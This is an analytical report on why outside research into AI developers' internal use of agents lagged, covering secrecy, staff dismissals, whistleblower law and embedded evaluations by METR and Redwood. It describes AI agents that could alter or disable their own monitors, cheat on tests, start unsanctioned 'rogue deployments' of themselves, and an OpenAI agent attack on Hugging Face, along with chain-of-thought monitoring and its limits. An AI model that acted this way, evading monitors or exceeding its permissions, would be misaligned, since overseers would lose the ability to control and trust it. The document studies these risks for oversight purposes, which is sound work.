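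The 2023 survey supports the explanation that the risk was studied late because it received little attention. Acharya and Delaney also complained that policymakers were debating "chatbots, deepfakes, and other more visible concerns", and Apollo Research wrote in announcing its report that much attention had gone to how AI systems interact with the public. These remarks deserve less weight than the survey, because people who introduce a new subject have some reason to call it neglected, while the survey's respondents were rating 50 practices at once. But the survey measured support for a practice, not how researchers spent their time. A researcher could agree that developers should assess internal deployments and still study something else because she had no way to observe them.

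There is little evidence that funders and journals delayed this research. The early work appeared as a blog post, nonprofit reports and a preprint, which fits this explanation, but AI researchers publish much of their work that way on any subject. Some funding was clearly available, since three nonprofits produced the 2025 work and Kwon wrote his paper with Casper during a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. A proper test would compare the grant applications and papers on internal use that funders and journals turned down with those on other AI risks.

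### Late to start, and late to measure

Whether secrecy was the main reason depends on which delay is meant. The Apollo report appeared in April 2025, 23 months after the single sentence on internal coding assistants in May 2023. Secrecy can't explain most of that delay, because the report used public documents. It may explain some of it, since developers had published few safety policies before late 2023, and a report written in the summer of 2023 would have had less material and been more speculative.

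After METR's post of January 2025, another 14 months passed before an outside researcher worked inside a developer and tested its internal monitoring. By then outsiders knew what they wanted to measure, and agents were capable enough to be worth measuring. What outsiders mainly lacked was access. According to Charnock and colleagues, internal use may be one of the easier subjects to study in the near term if outsiders have access, because the first embedded assessments have already focused on it.

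The studies that came closest to measuring real internal use, including METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring and the reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, depended on a company's cooperation. In both cases, researchers with days or weeks of access produced results that they could not have obtained from years of reading public documents. This is strong evidence that secrecy had become the main obstacle to measurement.

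This evidence is not conclusive, because companies may have let researchers in only once their agents were doing enough work to justify the effort. If so, the delay was also partly due to agents being less capable earlier. The public evidence can't separate the two explanations, because agents became more capable and developers became more open at around the same time.

Developers' own staff may be a better comparison. They had the logs all along, so if a lack of facts was the only obstacle, they should have measured the risk well before outsiders did. The public record suggests that in some respects they hadn't, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had thoroughly tested its human reviewers by late 2026. More openness could not have given outsiders results that didn't exist, but it might have let them point out that the tests were missing. This comparison is also imperfect, because staff may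 have made measurements that their employers never published.

Secrecy was probably a minor reason outsiders started studying the risk late. The modest abilities of early agents and the focus on public products explain more of the delay. From 2025 on, secrecy was probably the main reason the research consisted largely of arguments, legal analysis and experiments on public models.

### Did secrecy hide the signs that the question was urgent?

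Separating the two delays in this way may understate the effect of secrecy. The experts who ranked internal use 45th in 2023 were judging its importance by what they could see. If developers were hiding signs of danger, secrecy could have caused the lack of attention that seems to explain the late start.

Developers could have hidden how capable their models were. Outsiders usually learned what a model could do when it was released, and OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every seven months, a model six months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. Outsiders who relied on public models would therefore have reached any given level of concern about six months late. That delay is only about a quarter of the 23 months between the first brief warning and the first long report. This estimate assumes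 that six months was typical and that internal agents differed from public ones only by being newer. An internal agent with better tools and access to private code could have been further ahead.

At least by 2025, signs of heavy use were easier to find than signs of agents misbehaving, because developers advertised how much they used AI. Google announced how much of its code AI was generating, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a public goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Developers have more reason to hide cases where an agent ignored an instruction or broke through a restriction, and those cases are better evidence of danger than the amount of code AI writes.

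Visible accidents can change priorities quickly. Acharya and Delaney give the example of nuclear power, which grew steadily through the 1960s and 1970s until the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 spread opposition to it around the world. Similarly, Kwon and Casper say that companies often improve AI products once a problem becomes visible. An accident that stays inside a company can't produce either reaction.

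The response to the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much a visible incident matters. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched its own transcripts for similar cases, METR had called for independent investigations, and outside researchers had reconstructed the attack. If OpenAI had promptly published what its staff saw in late May, some of this work might have begun before the attack. But a report of a few agents getting online would have alarmed people less than a break-in at another company, so the response might have been smaller.

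Outsiders can't make even this rough estimate for 2023 and 2024, because they don't know what the developers saw. Agents could then work alone for only minutes, so they probably caused few dramatic incidents, but they may well have cheated on tests or written insecure code. A public count of such cases would have given researchers a baseline for judging how fast the problem was growing. Someone could still compile that count if the developers kept their logs from those years. Frequent misbehaviour would mean that secrecy delayed research by hiding how urgent it was, while a low count would strengthen the argument that there was little to study.

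## Did safety researchers at developers have reasons not to draw attention to their employers' practices?

Staff at the developers had the logs, permission lists and incident records that outsiders lacked. Yet the early warnings about internal AI use contain hardly any facts from inside a company, so safety researchers there may have had reasons to keep quiet.

Blaming the field's late start on these reasons requires showing three things: that staff had reasons for silence, that they stayed silent because of them, and that outsiders would have taken up the subject sooner if staff had spoken. Contracts, pay and past dismissals can settle whether the reasons existed. Showing that they kept staff silent would require finding employees who withheld a concern and learning why. The third point depends on what outsiders would have done with the information.

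Suppose a safety researcher notices that her company's agents can change the settings of the software that monitors them, and she tells only her manager. An outsider can't tell whether she told no one else because she feared for her job or because her manager fixed the fault within the hour and left her nothing to report.

### Confidentiality and shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, he had to either sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company or risk losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned). He refused to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the case.

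Sayidali and her co-authors campaign for stronger legal protection and present the case as part of a pattern. The case is good evidence that OpenAI gave at least one departing employee a strong reason to stay quiet, but it doesn't show how many others signed or what they would have said if they hadn't.

Non-disparagement agreements bar former employees from criticising the company, even if they reveal no secrets. Ordinary confidentiality duties let them call the company reckless but bar them from disclosing details such as its agents' access to the monitoring software. Researchers studying internal use mostly need the details that confidentiality covers. So when OpenAI withdrew the non-disparagement terms in its exit agreements, former staff became freer to criticise the company, but outsiders who wanted to know about permissions or incidents probably gained little.

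In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks the signers feared weren't yet illegal.

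The signers were describing their own situation, so the letter is some evidence that the agreements kept people quiet. But 13 people who chose to sign are a small and unrepresentative group. And their complaint was about the risks of advanced AI in general, so it can't show how much they were holding back about internal use.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office claims more broadly, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage current and former staff from going to the federal government. The office calls the use of such agreements "alleged", and the evidence does seem thinner for other companies than for OpenAI.

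Owning shares in the company can discourage an employee from speaking publicly, even if she has not signed an agreement to stay silent. If she reveals that AI agents have evaded the company's monitors, her shares may lose value. But she would lose more in a disaster, so she also has a financial reason to get the fault fixed. Together, these motives give her reason to tell a manager rather than a newspaper.

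### Fear of dismissal

OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner claims that the leak allegation was a pretext and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, finds him credible.

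According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

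An employee may keep quiet without proof that her company fires people for objecting. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that it does, she may decide that a minor concern isn't worth raising, even if her estimate is wrong.

Safety researchers at OpenAI may also have doubted that they could speak in confidence. After the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, an investigation cleared the way for him to rejoin the board. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published in May 2024, cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially.

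All of these cases come from OpenAI. They are weak evidence about how staff at Google or Meta judged the risk of speaking.

### Publication review, influence and attackers

Employers sometimes object when an employee wants to publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that the companies and universities they studied published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite press reports that DeepMind may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. They add that DeepMind had also shifted from pure research towards its Gemini product, which would reduce the number of papers even if nobody blocked any.

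If a company blocks a paper, the employee who wrote it did not choose to stay silent. A count of published papers therefore can't measure how willing staff are to speak. To distinguish employees who chose silence from those whose papers were blocked, a researcher would need the papers that staff submitted for internal approval and the company's decisions on them.

Strauss and colleagues also mention lawsuits. Detailed logs can reveal privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour by a model, and anyone who wants to sue the company could use published logs as evidence. A company's lawyers might therefore object to a paper on internal incidents even if its safety team wanted to publish it.

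Other employees may keep quiet to preserve their influence. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, until he resigned in May 2024. He then wrote publicly that he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for quite some time and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power.

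Leike therefore knew something important about how his employer divided its computing power, but he made this criticism publicly only once he was leaving. He may have thought he could change more from the inside, his contract may have restricted him, or both. His case is one of the clearer signs that insiders' knowledge reached the public late, though his remarks concerned resources for safety research, not what agents were doing inside the company.

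An employee may also worry about helping attackers. If our invented researcher announces that agents can switch off the monitors, a thief or a disloyal colleague learns it too. That is a good reason to keep the details private until the company has fixed the fault, but not to avoid the subject altogether. She could still write that developers should check whether their agents can change the monitoring settings, without saying what she found at her own company.

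Finally, a safety researcher may say nothing because she thinks the risk is small. In 2023 AI agents could do little on their own, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed that year gave precautions for internal use a low priority. Many of those experts did not work at AI companies, so staff could easily have held the same view without wanting to protect their employer.

### What company researchers publish

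Strauss and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence on which subjects company researchers choose. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an AI model, they classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability work, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

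They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to eight high-risk areas of public use, such as medicine and misinformation. To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided each paper among institutions by number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. After this adjustment, 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of all the universities' dealt with at least one of the eight areas. Both totals include papers unrelated to safety.

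Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use, and blame this on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. But only 6% of papers from universities, which have no AI products to protect, addressed these risks. The explanation also fits some research areas better than others. The percentages below come from dividing Strauss and colleagues' counts by the 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers left after the adjustment.

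| Area | Company papers | University papers | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 | 15 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy (flattering the user) | 6 | 16 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
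| Commercial uses, such as advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Relative to their output, company researchers wrote about accuracy twice as often as university researchers did. This suggests they weren't simply avoiding embarrassing subjects, since they would then have written little about their models' mistakes. Their focus on accuracy may still be commercial, because customers want fewer mistakes. The companies fall furthest behind in medicine and misinformation, where universities can draw on medical schools and social scientists. In most of the other areas the two groups are about equal, and the counts are so small that a few papers would change which group is ahead.

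None of the eight areas is internal use. Strauss and colleagues studied what happens once a product is on the market, and they left out system cards, where developers often report misbehaviour by their models. Their explanation would also work differently for internal use. They criticise company researchers for worrying too much about what an autonomous model might do, and that worry includes an agent sabotaging its developer's training code. A preoccupation with existential risk should therefore have made company researchers more interested in internal use.

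Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to observe a deployed system have economic and reputational reasons to play down its problems, while independent researchers lack incident reports, user logs and internal test results. Both points apply at least as strongly to AI that a company uses internally. Safety researchers at developers therefore probably had reasons to stay silent, but publication counts can't show whether any of them acted on those reasons.

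An anonymous survey of staff would be a better test. Respondents could say whether they had ever decided against raising a concern about internal AI use, whom they would have told, and what stopped them. The survey would also have to include former staff, since those with the strongest objections may be the first to leave.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making the company's models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

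All three had publicly criticised the race to build more capable AI. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Standard quotes both posts, which appeared about three weeks before the dismissals.

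The three researchers had been arguing inside the company about monitoring. The monitors for OpenAI's agents rely partly on the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning as it works. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI had recently redesigned its models to do more processing before writing each piece of that reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable, but people and monitors may understand less of what the models are doing. The researchers wanted developers to preserve the ability to read the chain of thought.

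Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes OpenAI's search in September for the source of a leak about its model designs. The company suspected three researchers of giving information about the designs to an outside safety researcher, so security staff called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. On some of the phones, the staff found that messages with this person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

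They say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason and gave them nothing in writing. The table combines their posts with details from their open letter of 8 October, as Financial Express and Understanding AI report them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was following company policy |
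| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared secrets; he removed sensitive details from documents first and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

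According to Global News, Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired the three of them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak thought the reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor what agents think. The letter also denied that the three had leaked anything about the new model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) prints in full, the company said it had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. According to KJZZ, OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once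 and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports, but gave no public details.

OpenAI's account has some support. The three had criticised the company openly for weeks before it fired them, so open criticism alone doesn't seem to have been enough. A company looking for a leak has good reason to look into disappearing messages between a suspect and the suspected recipient. Model designs are also plausibly worth protecting. When Anthropic gave METR staff "employee-like access" that month, it too told its employees not to share model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

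On the other side, many people use disappearing messages as a normal security precaution, and the setting doesn't reveal what the messages contained. The three people OpenAI fired at once had all been pressing for closer work with outsiders or for slower development. The company has published no evidence of the violations. Privacy could explain that, but it hardly explains why OpenAI gave the researchers themselves no written explanation. By contrast, Aschenbrenner says the company had told him explicitly which action got him fired.

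Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him for how he talked to METR, and OpenAI says that it dismissed people for mishandling information. Both could be describing the same conversations. If so, the dispute is about whether he broke a rule. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter says that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was writing its procedures as it went along. The text of the rules that applied in July and August and a list of what Korbak shared would each do much to settle this.

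By contrast, Wang's dismissal is evidence about contact with evaluators only if OpenAI used the email she opened as a pretext for firing her. An investigator could test this by comparing her treatment with that of less outspoken employees who had made similar mistakes, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would allow the comparison.

It is also unclear what information OpenAI believes was leaked, and to whom. The Wall Street Journal describes a suspected leak to an outside safety researcher, while the letter denies a leak to a news site. OpenAI may have suspected both leaks.

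The dismissals could discourage other employees whichever account is true. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people in retaliation would deny it as firmly as one that hadn't, so OpenAI's staff can't learn much from the denial. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid and unsure which contacts with outside experts were allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out the rules for working with outside organisations. If it did, employees would at least know which conversations could get them fired.

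So far, the evidence that people are afraid to speak out comes mostly from those who lost their jobs, and they have an interest in saying so. thezvi observed that staff still at OpenAI had not commented. They might have been afraid, or might have known too little about the case to say anything useful.

Wang wrote on X that she was worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India. Such fear would undermine one of the main advantages of embedded evaluators, who are supposed to hear informally about problems that staff wouldn't put in a report. On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company.

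### Staff who spoke up or invited scrutiny

At least one employee acted as if they had little to fear. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the internal systems that monitor Anthropic's agents, to look for weaknesses. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the exercise, and the company agreed to it. METR notes that the staff member started this collaboration separately from the assessment of four companies that was going on at the same time. The example comes from one company, though, and from an evaluator that depends on good relations with developers.

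Developers have also published unflattering facts in their own reports. Anthropic admitted that it had not tested its human reviewers extensively, and OpenAI's technical report described warnings the company had missed before the Hugging Face attack. Staff had to write these passages and defend them to colleagues, but management approved them, and OpenAI published its report only after the victim had made the attack public. The passages suggest that staff can sometimes persuade a company to disclose a problem, but they are weaker evidence that an employee could safely disclose one against the company's wishes.

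The largest public protest was an open letter of July 2026. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed it after the Hugging Face attack, calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, or "pacing", a term Wang had coined. In September Wang, who had signed the letter herself, put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of all employees at the leading developers.

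Only 13 people had signed the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the two letters asked for different things and the companies had grown, but growth alone can't easily explain a hundredfold difference. Federal law gave the later signers no better protection against dismissal. They may have been more worried about AI, or felt safer in a large group. Either way, fear of their employers didn't prevent a large number of people from criticising the industry where those employers could see it.

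The letter and Balesni's and Korbak's posts in September asked for a change of policy, and none of them required anyone to reveal a company secret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives", which is also a judgement about their direction. By 2026 employees seem to have been fairly free to give their opinion of AI development, but less free to share facts about permissions, monitors and incidents. Korbak's dispute with OpenAI arose over what he could tell outsiders.

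### Would outsiders have started sooner if staff had spoken?

The dismissals of October 2026 came too late to explain why outsiders wrote so little before 2025. Of the events described above, only OpenAI's exit terms, its 2024 dismissals and the complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter are early enough, and they may well have kept some former employees from speaking in 2023 and 2024.

But staff were never completely silent. Anthropic's safety policy discussed the dangers of internal use in 2023, and few outsiders followed it up. If a published policy attracted so little attention, a general warning from an employee might not have attracted much more. A specific warning could have. If an employee had reported in 2024 that her company's agents had tampered with its monitors, researchers would have had a case to study and journalists would have had a story.

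It is not known whether any employee had such a case to report. Agents were much weaker then, so there may have been few cases. Confidentiality duties and the fear of dismissal probably delayed the disclosure of some facts, which made later research less precise. There is only weak evidence that they caused the field to overlook the subject.

### Whistleblower law

In the United States, AI company employees who report a danger have uncertain legal protection. The country has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private-sector workers are generally protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of lawbreaking. Such laws may not protect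 an employee who reports that an AI agent can switch off its own monitor, since that may be dangerous without being illegal.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects some warnings about safety, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, the danger must reach a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That is a high bar for many of the problems an employee might notice. In June 2026, for example, on-call staff at OpenAI let the hacking test continue despite a security alert. An employee who wanted to warn officials then would have had to argue that the danger was on that scale, although even the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later killed nobody.

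Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would set a lower threshold for protection nationwide. It would cover people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not interpreted this phrase in the law for government employees to require a catastrophe. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger was real.

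The bill also covers security weaknesses that could let a foreign state or a hacker steal AI technology, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect former employees, who may be the freest to talk. The Legal 500 says it would also protect independent contractors, whereas Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added them.

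The bill would let an employee who suffered retaliation win back her job and double her lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). Unlike people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission, she would get no reward for the report itself. Someone in Kokotajlo's position, with nearly $2 million in shares at stake, might worry more about the shares than about lost wages. The bill would also bar companies from using contracts to force such disputes into private arbitration, so more of the facts could come out in court.

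LegisLetter's summary of the bill lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss as people an employee could warn, but not academics or nonprofit evaluators. The bill might therefore not have helped Korbak, if OpenAI did dismiss him over his conversations with METR. Outside researchers would benefit mainly when officials investigated a warning and published what they found.

Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). LegisLetter listed no further action by June 2026, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. In early November, The Legal 500 still described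 it as pending.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the protections' best chance of a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions.

At the end of November, members of Congress were still trying to add other measures to the defence bill, mainly restrictions on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, takes over in January 2027. If the protections haven't become law by then, their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

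## What happened when outside researchers were let in?

During 2026, while Congress was deciding whether to protect employees who report dangers, developers began giving a small number of outside evaluators access to unreleased models, confidential documents and, in a few cases, company offices. The developers did this voluntarily, so each could negotiate what the evaluators would see and what they could publish.

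### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It assessed the companies rather than individual models due for release, and asked how dangerous their internal agents were at the time.

The work went through several stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw (unedited) chain of thought.
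2. The companies answered a questionnaire and shared other confidential information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its confidential information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report, sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, and published it in May.

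METR wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For instance, agents might run copies of themselves on a company's spare servers to do work nobody had requested. METR divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the safeguards).

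METR tested the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The evidence on motive included the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue. On opportunity, METR found that monitoring varied in quality, but that reading an agent's written reasoning was likely to work because the models relied on that reasoning for hard tasks.

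METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The reassuring half of METR's conclusion is about active investigations, so it applies only once a company suspects something. It doesn't show how long a company might take to begin investigating. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect the agents to it.

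Outsiders could not have reached some of these findings from public documents. The companies gave METR enough information about the design of their best models for it to conclude that none could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. They also stated that they had not deliberately trained the models to make this reasoning look legible. Without both pieces of information, METR would have had much less reason to trust monitors that read the reasoning. Such information can go out of date, and METR would have to check again now that OpenAI has redesigned its models.

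METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It argues that assessing companies periodically is a better way to address the risks of misaligned agents than assessing each model at release, because an agent can do damage inside a company even when no release is planned.

### What the companies could keep out of the report

The agreements did not let the companies approve the public report as a whole, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they gave the companies other forms of control, which METR described in the report.

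Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left. The ability to withdraw also gave the four that stayed some bargaining power, because METR would have lost a quarter of its industry-wide assessment if one of them had left.

Companies could also remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. It said that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions.

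That statement is less useful to readers with a different question from METR's. If a company removed a sentence about how many of its agents can change production code, METR might reasonably decide that the sentence made little difference to its view of rogue deployments. A researcher studying permissions would want that number but could not know that METR had seen it.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Careful researchers often omit weak claims, but METR may have applied a stricter test to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, since it said that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced such decisions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore a poor guide to which of the four oversaw its agents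 best, although METR probably had more evidence on this than any other outsider.

### Researchers on site

METR also sent an employee to work alone inside Anthropic for three weeks early in the year, and published some of the findings in the *Frontier Risk Report*. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms of the OpenAI review.

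The two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. In both the Anthropic and OpenAI placements, the evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

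OpenAI received a 61-page internal report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future.

The risk of helping attackers may justify keeping most of such a report private, but it hardly justifies the rule about disclosing redactions. If the evaluators had written that OpenAI removed two passages on technical grounds, an attacker would have learned almost nothing, but other researchers would have known that the summary was incomplete.

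The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack took place the same summer under different terms. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have based their reconstruction of the attack on the incomplete set.

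In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators still could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators therefore couldn't run the further experiments that METR recommends for such inquiries.

OpenAI redacted confidential information from the resulting report. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said these changes removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

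METR worked under a fourth set of terms for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June. OpenAI let METR test the final model and a version without safeguards, and gave it updated answers to the earlier questionnaire. But METR had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team reviewed and approved the post before publication (METR, 2026).

| Work and date of publication | What the company controlled | What METR or its partner could tell readers |
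|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Use of its own confidential information | METR could mention redactions, and did so if it judged them highly relevant |
| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approval of the post | METR disclosed that OpenAI had approved it |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August | Redaction of confidential information | The investigators described how OpenAI's comments had changed the report |
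| Review of OpenAI's monitoring, October | Redaction of a short public summary | The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |

METR took part in all four projects, and OpenAI was the only company in three of them, but METR's freedom to publish did not steadily grow. It had more control over the May report than over the June post, and it could disclose less about redactions in October than in May. Readers therefore have to check the terms for each report to judge how far to trust it.

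### The promises of September 2026

In September, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He argued that they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. According to Reuters, he also said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon said the evaluators should have "editorial independence". Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

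Evaluators published minimum conditions in an open letter the same month. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, what appears to be the same letter also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess.

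Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet that last condition. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic had been running a joint business group since December 2025. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, while the nonprofits it was discussing pilots with would use their own money.

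Accenture's commercial ties don't prove that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic. Companies also pay their auditors, but auditors follow published standards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no settled standards for embedded evaluators' access, reporting or funding, so Faculty would have to show its independence mostly through what it publishes.

### The dispute over editorial control

Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

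The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They were considering having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

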